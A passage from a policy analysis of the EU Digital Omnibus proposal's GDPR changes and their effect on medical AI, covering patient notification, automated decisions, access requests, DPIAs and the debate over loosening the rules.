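A less prominent change could save the three hospitals more work. At present, a hospital that collected records directly from patients must inform them before reusing the records for research, even if most of those patients have moved. The GDPR waives this duty on grounds of disproportionate effort only for data obtained from elsewhere. The June draft would extend that exemption to the hospitals' own records, provided that they published the information instead. They could then announce the project prominently rather than write to up to 200,000 former patients. Patients would keep their right to object, but care.data shows that a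 notice achieves little if hardly anyone sees it.

### Automated decisions and access to records

The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The Council's June draft went back to wording Article 22 as a right but kept the clarification about contracts. White's summary of the October position does not mention Article 22, so the June wording is only a guide to what governments now want.

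Neither version would let the sepsis model decide on treatment by itself, because both keep the stricter rule for health data. The change matters more to banks and online shops.

Patients could lose more through the proposed limits on access requests. In *FT v DW* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of her dental records even though she wanted them for a possible negligence claim. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse a request if someone abused the right of access for purposes "other than the protection of their data". A hospital might have tried to use this to refuse a patient who suspected that a missed alert had harmed her. The June draft instead required an abusive intention, such as trying to provoke a refusal in order to claim damages. A patient's request for evidence of a medical error should not count as abusive under that test.

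The package would also introduce a common EU template for DPIAs and a single list of projects that need a DPIA. This is one of the more useful changes for developers working in several countries, because it would reduce repeated work while keeping the risk analysis in place. The EDPB and EDPS supported this change.

### Should the rules be loosened?

Businesses disagree about how much is wrong with the GDPR. Sweden's business federation called the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in the wrong direction (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). The law firm Noerr argues that the Commission was right to judge identifiability separately for each organisation (*Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*). But the European technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the GDPR "a fit-for-purpose framework" and said the main problem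 was the rules on cookies and other data on people's devices.

The best argument for loosening the rules is that patients also suffer when a useful model is delayed or trained on a distorted sample. This supports fewer consent requirements and faster, more uniform approvals, but not a narrower definition of personal data, because the current definition caused neither the distortion found in the consent studies nor the approval delays.

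Opponents worry that companies will use exceptions written for research or accidental collection to amass personal data. EDRi accepted that the Council's first changes had preserved important safeguards, but its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) warned that other changes could still weaken those safeguards in practice. The IQVIA decision shows that the privacy risk is real in health care.

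The omnibus proposal would do little for medical AI. A developer who wants hospital records from five countries has to satisfy five sets of national rules under Article 9, and the proposal would leave all five in place. A research exception that applied directly across the EU, with fixed safeguards and an opt-out, would help much more. The EHDS should provide something similar from 2029, so legislators would do more for patients by funding the new access bodies properly and making sure people know they can opt out.

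Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that, and any of these provisions could still change.
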